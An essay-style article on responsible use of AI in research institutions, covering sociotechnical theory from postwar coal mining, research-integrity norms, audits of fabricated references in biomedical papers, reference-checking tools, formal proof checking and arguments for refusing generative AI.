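# Responsible use of AI in research institutions: support, research values and human-centred design

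## What it means to bring AI into a research institution

Research institutions are organisations, such as universities, public institutes and teaching hospitals, that employ people to produce knowledge and are responsible for how they do it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have had to decide what part artificial intelligence (AI) should play in that work. The decision mostly concerns generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions, but increasingly it also concerns AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. A university can buy these tools for its staff, forbid some uses, teach people to use them well, or leave people to make their own arrangements, which is also a policy even if it is unwritten.

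Responsible use of AI keeps to research values, the standards by which researchers judge work, such as reliability, honesty and openness. Much of the thinking about how to achieve this takes a sociotechnical view, which holds that a technology's results depend on the people, rules, incentives and skills around it as well as on the technology itself. If that view is right, the same language model could improve research in one department and harm it in ways that are hard to notice in another, and a university would learn only part of what it needs to know by testing the model alone.

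### One project, from application to publication

A university group might want to test a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. The group would start with a grant application, and a language model can draft much of it. The funder may use AI too. The Research Council of Norway was already using machine learning in grant management when Chubb, Cowling and Reed (2021) surveyed the field in *Speeding up to keep up*.

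AI can also help researchers read the literature. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts an example from the history of computer-aided discovery. In 1986, Don Swanson combined papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, and arrived at a hypothesis about fish oil and the syndrome that no publication had stated. Language models now search and summarise papers on request, and in a system called Co-Scientist, several AI agents generate, criticise, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses.

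Once the group has a hypothesis and ethical approval, it collects data. Software transcribes the patient interviews. An agent can write the statistical code, run it, inspect the output, find its errors and change its plan. If the project includes laboratory work, the group might use a self-driving laboratory, in which a machine chooses the next experiment, performs it and learns from the result. King traces that design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that he and his colleagues described in 2015.

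The last stages of research are writing and review. A model can draft the manuscript, and The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, ran a whole computational study, from the idea through code and analysis to a finished paper and a simulated peer review. Journal editors may use software to pick reviewers or flag plagiarism. Some of these uses predate chatbots. Chubb and her co-authors cite statcheck, a 2016 program whose developers found statistical errors in roughly half of psychology papers.

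In August 2026, King argued that machines can now automate the individual components of science, and that the remaining problem is to join them up. King built robot scientists for a living and so has a stake in this, but his claim about the components is no longer a bold one. He thinks progress towards machines capable of Nobel-quality discoveries, a goal its proponents set for 2050, is ahead of schedule. He also grants that human scientists are still better at tacit experimental understanding, moral responsibility, and telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

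King separates AI assistants, which support a researcher who directs them closely, from agentic systems, which plan and execute a computational workflow by themselves. The difference matters in practice to an institution because a researcher who asks an assistant for a paragraph reads the paragraph, while one who has an agent clean and analyse a dataset may see only the result of many choices, any of which could have been wrong.

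### Who decides

Suppose a doctoral student on the Raynaud's project wants to use a language model to sort sixty patient interviews by theme. She decides whether to use one and how carefully to check the result. Her supervisor decides whether she should learn to sort interviews by hand first. The ethics committee judges whether the patients' consent covers sending their words to an outside company. The IT department determines which tools may hold confidential data, and the procurement office negotiates the contract that sets whether the supplier may keep that data. If she wants to add published articles, the library's licences with publishers also apply.

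Further from the researcher, university leaders set the general policy, the budget and the criteria for promotion, which determine how rushed she is. The funder attaches conditions to the grant, and the publisher decides what she must declare when she submits the paper. An afternoon's work therefore falls under nine groups of people, few of whom talk to one another. Each group can do its own job properly and the research can still go wrong. For example, the IT department might approve a secure tool when the consent form has promised patients that only the research team will handle their words.

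*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), published by ALLEA, the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, is the nearest thing Europe has to a common statement of these duties. Under the code, institutions provide training, clear procedures and data infrastructure, and they protect researchers from undue pressure. Supervisors mentor their teams and lead by example. Reviewers keep manuscripts confidential, and anyone who assesses papers, grant proposals or candidates for promotion discloses any use of AI in the assessment. The code names no duties for libraries, IT departments or procurement offices. This gap matters because these offices often decide which tools researchers can use, and on what terms, before any question of individual conduct arises. They also provide much of an institution's support for researchers: the rules, training, staff time,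 tools and advice that allow them to use AI well or to decline to use it.

### Coal, and the idea of a sociotechnical system

The sociotechnical view comes from mining. In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was doing badly. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute, a centre for social research in London, with Ken Bamforth, a former miner.

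Before mechanisation, small groups of miners managed themselves and were responsible for the whole cycle of getting coal. The machinery of "longwall" mining, in which many men worked one long face, ended this arrangement. Each man now had one task, nobody on the face was responsible for the whole cycle, and supervisors had to coordinate the work, which they did by coercion. In their 1951 analysis, Trist and Bamforth wrote that effective mining required "a social and a technological whole" (quoted in Guest, Knox and Warhurst, 2022, *Humanizing work in the digital age*).

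The pair had reason to think that the machines alone were not to blame. At Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire, better roof control had made it possible to work the Haighmoor seam on short faces, and the miners had proposed their own way of staffing it. Groups swapped roles and shifts and needed little supervision. Output was high and accidents were infrequent, and the work was more mechanised than it had been for the old groups. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, saying it would raise expectations the board could not meet.

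Trist concluded that an organisation's economic performance and its workers' satisfaction both depend on how well its people and equipment fit together. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules, incentives and working habits that determine what it does in practice. Trist emphasised that organisations have a choice, because the same machine allows several ways of organising the work around it.

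Later research in the Durham coalfield quantified the idea. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from an extract of their 1963 book, compares two longwall faces with the same cutting technology. On one, 14 separate groups were each paid for a single task. On the other, 41 men shared one pay note and rotated through the jobs. The divided team spent 32% of its time at the face on work outside the main cycle, compared with 0.5% for the shared team. Most of the divided team's extra work was created by one group for another. Cuttermen, whose pay depended on yards cut, left coal for the fillers to dig out, and fillers set the roof supports without much thought for the men who had to move them. Nobody objected, because the extra work was paid. The divided team missed 20.0% of shifts and the shared team 8.2%. After allowances for local conditions, the divided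 team produced 78% of its face's estimated potential and the shared team 95%.

The comparison has serious limitations. There was only one face of each kind, and the seam sections differed enough that the researchers had to compare each face with an estimate of what it could have yielded. The shared team had picked its own members. It also had a different pay system, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rotating jobs from that of pooling wages. Trist and colleagues claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size, which seems about right.

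The arrangement proved much harder to spread than to find. Guest and colleagues describe an experiment with group working in four Indian weaving mills. By 1970 the groups had survived intact in one mill, deteriorated in two and vanished from the fourth. They also cite a 1982 review of 134 experiments in the United States, only 16% of which had involved any technical change. The reformers were social scientists and mostly redesigned the social side of the work. The record therefore gives decent support to the claim that organisation changes what a machine achieves, but less to the hope that outsiders can deliberately set up the right organisation and make it last.

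In a research group, each stage hands its work to the next. A student who accepts a plausible AI summary of forty papers may save herself a week but create more than a week of extra work for the statistician or the journal's reviewer. A rule against accepting such summaries may not help. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that management's regulations take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice, which develops largely from informal talk and shared habit.

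Human-centred design tries to fit a tool to its users and their work. Designers study both and test the tool with users repeatedly. According to Herrmann, human-centred design of AI aims to preserve human skill and autonomy as automation spreads, and to let people understand and steer what the system does.

### What counts as good research

Research quality cannot be measured directly, so judging whether AI has made research better or worse requires an account of what good research is. The classic account is sociological. Merton (1942) wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* while the Nazi government was dividing physics into Aryan and non-Aryan kinds, and he wanted to identify what such attacks threatened. He called it the ethos of science, a set of values and norms that scientists feel bound by. He thought nobody had codified it, but one could infer it from scientists' habits, their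 writings, and their indignation when somebody violated it.

Merton named four norms of science. Universalism means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the race, nationality or standing of the person making it. Communism, in Merton's sense, means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition, so secrecy violates the norm. Disinterestedness directs science towards the common enterprise rather than private gain. Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that Merton meant it as a feature of the institution, so it does not require individual scientists to be unusually selfless. Organised scepticism means scrutinising claims critically before accepting them.

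AI might conflict with some research values. A commercial model whose maker keeps its training data secret fits poorly with common ownership, at least when a result depends on the model. Scrutiny takes time, and a tool that helps researchers produce more papers does not give them more time to check those papers unless they also use it for checking.

Merton was describing a conscience. The European code is closer to a rulebook, and according to ALLEA the European Commission treats it as the primary integrity standard for all the research projects that the EU funds. It rests on four principles:

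- **Reliability** concerns the quality of research, in its design, methods, analysis and use of resources.
- **Honesty** means carrying out, reviewing and reporting research in a transparent, fair, full and unbiased way.
- **Respect** extends to colleagues, research participants, society, ecosystems, cultural heritage and the environment.
- **Accountability** runs from the idea to the publication, and takes in management, training, supervision and wider effects on society.

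The 2023 revision of the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity extended its standards to AI. Researchers are to report their use of AI and automated tools in a way that fits the norms of their discipline and helps others to verify or replicate the work. The code lists hiding the use of AI in creating content or drafting publications as an unacceptable practice, alongside misusing statistics and withholding data, but outside the traditional core of misconduct, which is fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Authors must also agree to be responsible for the content, which software cannot do. The code takes a sociotechnical view of misconduct by directing investigators to consider the part that institutions played in a breach as well as the individual's.

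### Worries from before the chatbots

Researchers were thinking about these matters before ChatGPT existed. In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics in the UK, continental Europe, Canada and the US who worked on the future of AI or its use in creative work. They came from computer science, robotics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities.

Most of what they said was favourable. They wanted help with searching the literature, sorting archives and formatting references, and several called this work "drudgery" or something similar. Two described causes of the drudgery. One scientist observed that "the rate at which we're publishing stuff is exploding", and added that it should not be. Another said that computing had made forms and procedures easier to multiply, so some of the time it saved was spent on more bureaucracy. A third, in the social sciences, wondered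 whether universities short of money would use programs that did not fully work as an excuse to cut staff.

One interviewee also worried about the loss of skills. They cited Ewa Luger's research with accountants, who learn their trade partly by looking through receipts, and argued for "understanding what those skills are before you rip them away". Researchers may likewise learn from tedious work such as searching the literature.

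Chubb and her co-authors concluded that thoughtless use of AI could speed research up merely to keep up with performance metrics, harming its quality and the lives of the people doing it. They called for more forethought and a wider range of voices in policy, in keeping with the science policy tradition of responsible research and innovation. Their warning about metrics is largely their own interpretation of scattered remarks and earlier literature on academic life. The interviewees were AI specialists, speaking during a lockdown and answering questions that invited them to imagine uses for AI. The study is therefore good evidence that informed people saw the danger early, but it doesn't reliably show how many researchers shared the fear.

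The interviewees also overlooked some issues. All of them worried about bias where AI makes judgements, but most didn't mention peer review, and none mentioned using AI to evaluate research, which some funders had already begun to explore.

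## The argument that technical fixes are not enough

Suppose the doctoral student on the Raynaud's project asks a language model for papers on fish oil and circulation, and one of the papers it lists does not exist. She is behind schedule and pastes the list into her draft. Her supervisor and the journal's reviewers read the results but skip the references, and the fabricated reference appears in print.

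The obvious response is to get a better model, or to install software that looks up every reference. Either would be a technical fix, a change to a model or its software meant to solve a problem without changing the organisation around it. People who take the sociotechnical view reply that such fixes are not enough. Set out in full, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When AI damages research, the damage comes from the interplay of the model, the task, people's incentives and the rules they work under.
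2. A technical fix changes only the model or the software.
3. A cause that lies anywhere else therefore remains.
4. So technical fixes alone will not prevent the damage.

The claim about interplay fits the student's case. A model invented the reference, she was under deadline pressure and did not check it, and neither her supervisor nor the reviewers thought that checking was their job. But some failures have a single cause. A transcription program that drops the word "not" from every interview will ruin the data of a well-run department as much as a chaotic one's, and the solution is to fix the program. Researchers would have to study actual failures to find out how many are of each kind, because this does not follow from the definition of a sociotechnical system.

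A technical fix by definition directly alters only the technology, but it can also change how people work. If a journal's submission system rejected every manuscript with an untraceable reference, authors would soon check their references before submitting, even if nobody retrained them or rewrote their contracts. Trist's account of the coalfields supports this expectation, since new machinery there reorganised the miners' work.

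The argument's weak point is the inference that a failure will remain because one of its causes does. A fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen, so a fire blanket can put it out by cutting off the oxygen, even though the fuel remains. If a failure needs several causes at once, removing any one of them prevents it. The student's haste, for example, could not put an invented paper into print if her model never invented one. The interplay of causes is therefore as much a reason for hope about technical fixes as for doubt.

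The argument therefore needs the further premise that the remaining causes can produce the same failure in another way, or a different failure that is about as bad. This will often be true in research, because haste and weak checking cause many kinds of failure. For example, a student who is too rushed to check whether a paper exists won't have time to read it either. But the premise is a factual claim about particular cases, and only evidence about those cases can support it.

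### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described five "traps" that cause computer scientists who try to build fair software to lose sight of the people around it. Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what is inside the box and where the inputs came from. This habit makes code reusable, but it causes trouble with something like fairness, which is a property of the court or employer using a program, not of the program itself. Most of the paper's examples come from criminal courts, but each trap has a counterpart in research.

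Designers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system that produces the result. A developer might promise that a tool for scoring defendants will keep racial disparities below a set limit if the court applies certain thresholds. Judges follow such scores only some of the time, so the promise no longer holds. Similarly, a developer might show that a program for sifting the medical literature keeps 95 of every 100 relevant papers. If the researchers then discard many of those papers after a glance at the title, their review will contain far fewer than 95. The developer measured only the program, but the quality of the review also depends on the researchers.

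The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool from a setting it suits to one it does not. Selbst and colleagues give the example of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for the electricity. A program that checks references against biomedical databases would have similar problems in a history department. It would flag careful scholarship as suspicious because historians cite letters, parish registers and books that those databases do not list.

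Some concepts lose part of their meaning when a designer turns them into a formula, a problem known as the formalism trap. For example, firing someone because of her race is illegal but firing her for a legitimate reason is not, and a formula based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Originality in research presents a similar problem. If a funder scored the novelty of proposals by how little their wording resembled earlier papers, a muddled proposal with unusual vocabulary would score highly. Researchers also disagree about whether repeating an old experiment can count as original work, and adopting a formula would settle the question without debate.

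A new tool also changes the behaviour and values of the people who receive it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. They cite a study of two hospitals where, after CT scanners arrived, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results. In a university, a supervisor who learns that a model can summarise forty papers in an afternoon may start to expect a literature review every month, so the time saved goes into meeting a higher quota.

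Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may not involve technology. A funder whose staff cannot get through forty-page progress reports could buy a model to summarise them, or it could ask for two-page reports instead.

Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers take the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate at all. This is good advice for universities too, because the question is much easier to ask before they sign a contract. Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) offer a reason in *Position* why people so often skip it. Doctors, engineers and computer scientists learn to narrow a problem until it fits a technical description, which tends to leave out its history and politics.

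Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that designers can fall into, but they do not count how often this happens or compare tools whose designers avoided the traps with tools whose designers did not. They also do not reject technical work. They concede that nobody can model every person and institution around a tool, and they advise designers to include at least one technical element and one social element within the boundary of what they model, and to state what lies outside it.

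### Where the obstacles lie

If the causes of a failure lie outside the software, it helps to know where. Nabavi and Browne (2022), in *Five Ps*, adapted an idea from systems thinking, that some places in a system give more leverage than others. One of their five Ps is the problem itself. The other four are zones in which people can intervene. Applied to fabricated references, the zones might look like this:

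| Zone | What people change there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Algorithms and settings | A supplier trains its model to offer only references that it has looked up |
| Process | Technical and social procedures, and feedback | A journal checks every reference list on submission |
| Pathway | Rules, incentives and flows of information | A university stops counting papers when it promotes people |
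| Purpose | Intentions and ways of thinking | Researchers come to treat a reference list as a record of what they have read |

Interventions at the level of purpose could change the most, and they are the hardest to bring about.

Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), used the four zones to compare what stands in the way of responsible AI with what organisations do about it. From earlier research, mostly on people who build AI in companies, Ruster drew four barriers:

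- **Perceived neutrality.** Developers think of themselves as making a neutral component, and of its use as somebody else's affair.
- **Lack of power to act.** Software engineers could identify ethical problems without any checklist, but many kept quiet because they feared for their income, their future employment or their visas.
- **Modularity.** Each team builds one part and passes it on, so nobody grasps the whole system and harm is always another team's job.
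- **Organisational culture.** Checklists help where they fit the way people already work and the culture supports them, and do little elsewhere.

All four have close parallels in universities. The nine groups with a say in how the student sorts her interviews are an example of modularity. A doctoral student whose visa and future references depend on her supervisor cannot easily object when he lets an AI agent clean the data unsupervised.

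According to Ruster, these barriers operate in all four zones, while technical approaches reach only parameters and processes. Ruster calls this a "profound mismatch" and recommends sociotechnical approaches alongside the technical ones. The mismatch is less striking than it sounds, because part of it follows from Ruster's definitions. Ruster counts an approach as technical if it treats responsibility as a problem with known solutions that an organisation can apply through its existing structures. An approach that aimed to change those structures or their purpose would therefore count as sociotechnical.

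Ruster's definition of technical fixes includes questionnaires, impact assessments and audits as well as software toolkits, so the criticism also applies to a university that gives people a form to fill in. Ruster also cites a 1990s survey of the largest American companies. Most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes, but the companies differed widely in whether they put them into practice. This is at least as much evidence against relying on written rules as against relying on software. Ruster shows which barriers the sociotechnical alternatives address but gives no measurements of whether they work.

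### Fabricated references as a test

Fabricated references are a good test of the argument because the error is fairly easy to define and several teams have now counted it. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They checked references with a PubMed identifier, a number that links to a record in the main biomedical index. Software compared each cited title with the title on record, and a language model filtered out mismatches that were only abbreviations or slips. The team counted a remaining mismatch as fabricated if the cited title appeared in none of four large databases.

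The audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, or about one fabricated reference in every 24,000. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and in early 2026 (the audit covered the first seven weeks) it reached one in 277, about a tenfold increase since 2023 in the share of papers affected. The audit's headline increase of "more than 12 times" refers instead to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

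In a blind check of 500 entries, the software was correct about 91% of the references it had classed as fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed, but it probably missed most of them, because it skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and an invented paper is unlikely to have one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central, the archive used in the Columbia audit, and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Some titles have no match because databases have gaps and software misreads documents, so the team took the rate of unmatched titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that PubMed Central gained about 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025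 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Their estimate for all four collections in 2025 was 146,932.

The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level, and it cannot show that any particular reference is fabricated. But the gap is so large that one in 277 looks like a minimum.

Language models improved over these years, and many gained the ability to search the web, but Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of the problem levelling off in 2025. Greater use of the models could explain this. The number of fabricated references in print is the number of references that researchers take from models, multiplied by the share that are fabricated and by the share of those that nobody catches. A better model lowers only the share that are fabricated. If it halves that share while researchers take three times as many references, the total still rises by half.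 The data cannot show that this happened, since some authors may have used old or free models, but it is the pattern to expect if the sociotechnical argument is right.

The evidence on catching errors supports the same conclusion. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GhostCite* and received 94 valid responses. Among authors, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers did not inspect references thoroughly. The survey is small, but the fabricated references that get past editors suggest that its respondents answered truthfully. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. On arXiv, the large preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got past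 the moderators.

Most of the growth in errors was in papers where only a small share of the references failed to match, so the errors do not come from a few fraudsters. Affected papers tended to come from newcomers. On arXiv, their last-named authors had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers, though by 2025 the two groups were publishing about the same amount.

### What a reference checker catches

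Citation-checking software addresses the part of the problem that is easiest to reach. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents, having first established by hand that 33 of the references were faulty. The most sensitive checker, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

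Faulty references are much rarer than one in three in real manuscripts, which makes false alarms a more serious problem. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested verifiers on 2,526 real and fabricated references, then calculated how each would perform if 2% of references were fabricated, a rate they regard as realistic for a conference. The best independent verifier at that rate was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 47.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 5% of the real references. In a set of 1,000 references with 20 fabrications, it would flag about 10 of the fabrications and 49 of the 980 real references, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. At the 0.27% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, less than 3% of its flags would be correct.

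Giving the models access to databases did not solve this. When Kim and colleagues let a model look references up, it tended to flag any reference missing from even one database, although every database has gaps. A two-stage design did much better. A rule-based program settled the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to a language model. Together they caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, about a third of the flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test and treat the result as an upper limit. Even so, it shows that checkers could improve a lot, so an argument for organisational change should not depend on their remaining inaccurate.

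How much of a burden false alarms are depends on who has to check them. An author with forty references could run RefChecker, get perhaps twenty false alarms, and clear them in an hour or so, since she should have the papers to hand. A conference that ran the same program on thousands of submissions would be overwhelmed. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 turned out to be invalid. The same program, with the same error rate, can therefore be useful to an author before submission and unworkable for a conference afterwards. When to run the check, and who should run it, are organisational decisions that probably matter more than the choice of program.

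Someone must also decide what a flag means. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of the verifiers changed with the definition of a fabricated reference, such as whether it included a real paper attributed to the wrong conference. Conferences have not agreed on a definition, which makes this a current example of the formalism trap.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) shows that penalties are also disputed. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, think that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because its authors took responsibility for all of it. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the missing sources, such as one in the audit where 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one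 or two fabricated references, and he considers many of these honest mistakes. The publisher PLOS lets the authors' institutions decide whether there was misconduct. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

### What it misses

A reference checker can confirm that a paper exists and that its details are right, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than fabrication and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

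A list of references can also be biased when every reference is real and accurate, and checking each one for errors won't reveal this. In papers with at least one fabricated reference, Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references favoured productive, highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers did. A model probably suggested many of those genuine references too.

Pressure to publish may also contribute. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that academic life creates "a perverse incentive for fast science" and that she was not surprised to see people cut corners. This is an expert's judgement, and none of the counts of fabricated references measured pressure directly. Newcomers are over-represented, which is consistent with her explanation but could equally be due to inexperience.

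If every journal had a perfect reference checker, the Raynaud's student, still behind schedule, would learn that one of the papers she cited did not exist and would ask the model for another. The new paper would be real, but she would not read it. The remaining causes would thus produce a different failure, as argued, though a slightly less serious one, because a sceptical reader can open a real paper and find that it does not support the claim. A perfect checker would be well worth having, but it would not solve the more serious problem of citing papers without reading them.

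It is uncertain how long this will remain true. Several teams are developing software that compares a claim with the text of the paper it cites, and language models keep getting better at reading. If such software becomes reliable, it may resolve the problem of misreported sources, as technical fixes have for invented ones, and the sociotechnical argument will have to be based on other failures.

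### Proof checking as a counterexample

The strongest counterexample comes from mathematics, where computers can check proofs. People or AI systems write out every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the author was hurried, ambitious or dishonest, or the proof came from a model whose workings nobody understands.

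In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Those errors had survived in academia, where few people have the time or incentive to check thousands of pages. The new proof removed the errors but did not change those conditions.

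A proof-checking program rejects bad proofs even though everything that causes people to write them remains. It can do this because the standard for a valid proof is formal, so a programmer can write it down without losing anything. The standard for whether a reference exists is almost as clear, but the databases that record references are incomplete. Statcheck, a program that looks for statistical errors in psychology papers, also comes fairly close, because a reported test result either agrees with the figures beside it or does not. Deciding whether a paper supports a claim more often requires interpretation, and deciding whether a question deserves five years of somebody's life is entirely a matter of judgement.

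Even in mathematics, people must check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, and they must choose which theorems to prove. A department that promoted mathematicians by their number of verified theorems would get many theorems of little interest. The sociotechnical argument does not apply universally, but it holds where judging the work requires interpretation. That includes most of the Raynaud's group's work, from sorting its interviews to deciding whether a small improvement in circulation matters to a patient.

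### The case for refusing AI

Some critics believe the sociotechnical argument does not go far enough. If a software update can leave haste and commercial pressure in place, a training course and a policy document probably can too. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) sets non-use of generative AI as the default for a research group at Trinity College Dublin whose main work is evaluating AI. Members who want to use it must justify doing so.

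The Lab gives two kinds of reason. The first concerns how companies make and sell the technology, including environmental damage, the exploitation of workers, the extraction of data and the concentration of power in a few firms. The Lab says these make responsible use "difficult, if not impossible". A university's rules about checking and disclosure do not address these problems, which are beyond the reach of most institutional measures. The second concerns science itself. Commercial models are opaque, and their makers keep changing and withdrawing them, so a researcher who used one to classify data may be unable to repeat her analysis a year later.

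In practice the Lab's position is less absolute than its reasons suggest. It grants that some uses may have real research value, and accepts AI for writing code when the researcher has set the design. It strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses or synthesise findings, and rules out heavy delegation. It asks members to write down why they want to use a model, and to look first for other software or a colleague who could help. The Lab evidently thinks an institutional policy like this can change what people do, provided it starts from refusal.

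In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and her colleagues compared the spread of AI to that of tobacco and the combustion engine, which societies also took up uncritically and came to regret. They objected that universities do not treat rejecting AI as a valid position in teaching or research, and they wanted universities to resist the industry's marketing and to protect expertise, critical thinking and academic freedom. The objection about choice is hard to dismiss, because an institution that trains everyone to use AI well but gives nobody a practical way to decline it has already decided that they will use it.

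The main reply is that refusing to use AI also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because they consist of work that never gets done. In the Columbia audit, for example, Topaz and colleagues used a language model to separate fabricated references from clumsy ones. Without it, they would have needed another way to sift the mismatches among 97 million references, so a strict refusal would have made it harder to document one of the main harms that critics of AI now cite. The published proof of the classification theorem would probably also have kept its errors for longer. In medicine, slower research can mean that patients wait longer for a treatment.

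Refusing to use AI is also harder for some researchers than for others. The Lab suggests working with local experts instead of a model, which is excellent advice at a large university with a statistics department but much less useful to a researcher at a small college who has nobody to ask. An experienced professor can give up AI and keep most of her skills and reputation, while a newcomer who gives it up may be competing for jobs with people who still use it.

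None of this answers the objections about labour or the concentration of power, because a useful tool can still come from an industry that behaves badly. Hartman and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They complain that "responsible AI" has no stable definition and doesn't specify who is responsible, for what, and to whom. They propose reform, in which AI researchers should work with the people a tool will affect, settle methods and ethical commitments for that setting, and test the tool in stages before relying on it. This would help with tools that researchers build for themselves, but it offers much less to a university that buys a finished product from a large company and has little say in how the company made it.

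The Lab also has a reason for its default that does not apply everywhere. A group that evaluates commercial models has to worry about using one such model to measure another. The Raynaud's group does not have this problem when it uses a model to write a plotting script. It could still adopt the burden of justification for particular tasks, such as a student's first sorting of interviews, where she learns to judge the work by doing it.

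## What happens to research when many researchers use AI

A research group deciding whether to use AI will mostly think about its own work, such as whether the literature search will go faster and whether anyone will catch the errors. It has little reason to weigh the consequences for other people. If many groups make the same sensible choice, they could end up with a research system that none of them wanted.

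Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe three ways in which this can happen and match a different remedy to each:

| How private and collective gains part | Matching remedy |
|---|---|
| Evaluators cannot tell AI-assisted work from unassisted work | Disclosure of what AI did |
| Choices that suit each researcher narrow the knowledge that all of them share | Monitoring the collective effects, and making people take account of the costs they cause |
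| AI absorbs the tasks through which researchers acquire skill | Training that varies with career stage and with how a person uses AI |

They argue that any single remedy would address at most one of these problems. Their paper grew out of a debate in Lucca in April 2026, mainly among economists and scholars of innovation. The motion was that the benefits of generative AI in research outweigh its risks and that academia's existing self-regulation can manage those risks. Support slipped from 10–6 to 9–8. Those who changed sides still accepted the benefits but rejected the claim about self-regulation. The group was very small and unrepresentative, but it identified the real disagreement, which is less about whether AI helps the person using it than about who protects everyone else's interests.

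### How much do individual researchers gain?

The argument assumes that researchers who use AI gain from it. The largest study of whether they do mostly concerns older kinds of AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI-based research from titles and abstracts, and used it to identify 310,957 such papers (0.75%). Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became team leaders 1.37 years sooner.

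These are correlations. A scientist who takes up machine learning may already have been more ambitious, better funded or better at programming than her colleagues. Hao and colleagues still found the gap when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes such differences a less likely explanation, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully identify the cause. Their results also provide little evidence about chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which classify data and images and long predate ChatGPT. They call their analysis of generative AI preliminary. Someone who used a chatbot to write up an ordinary biology experiment would probably count as a non-user.

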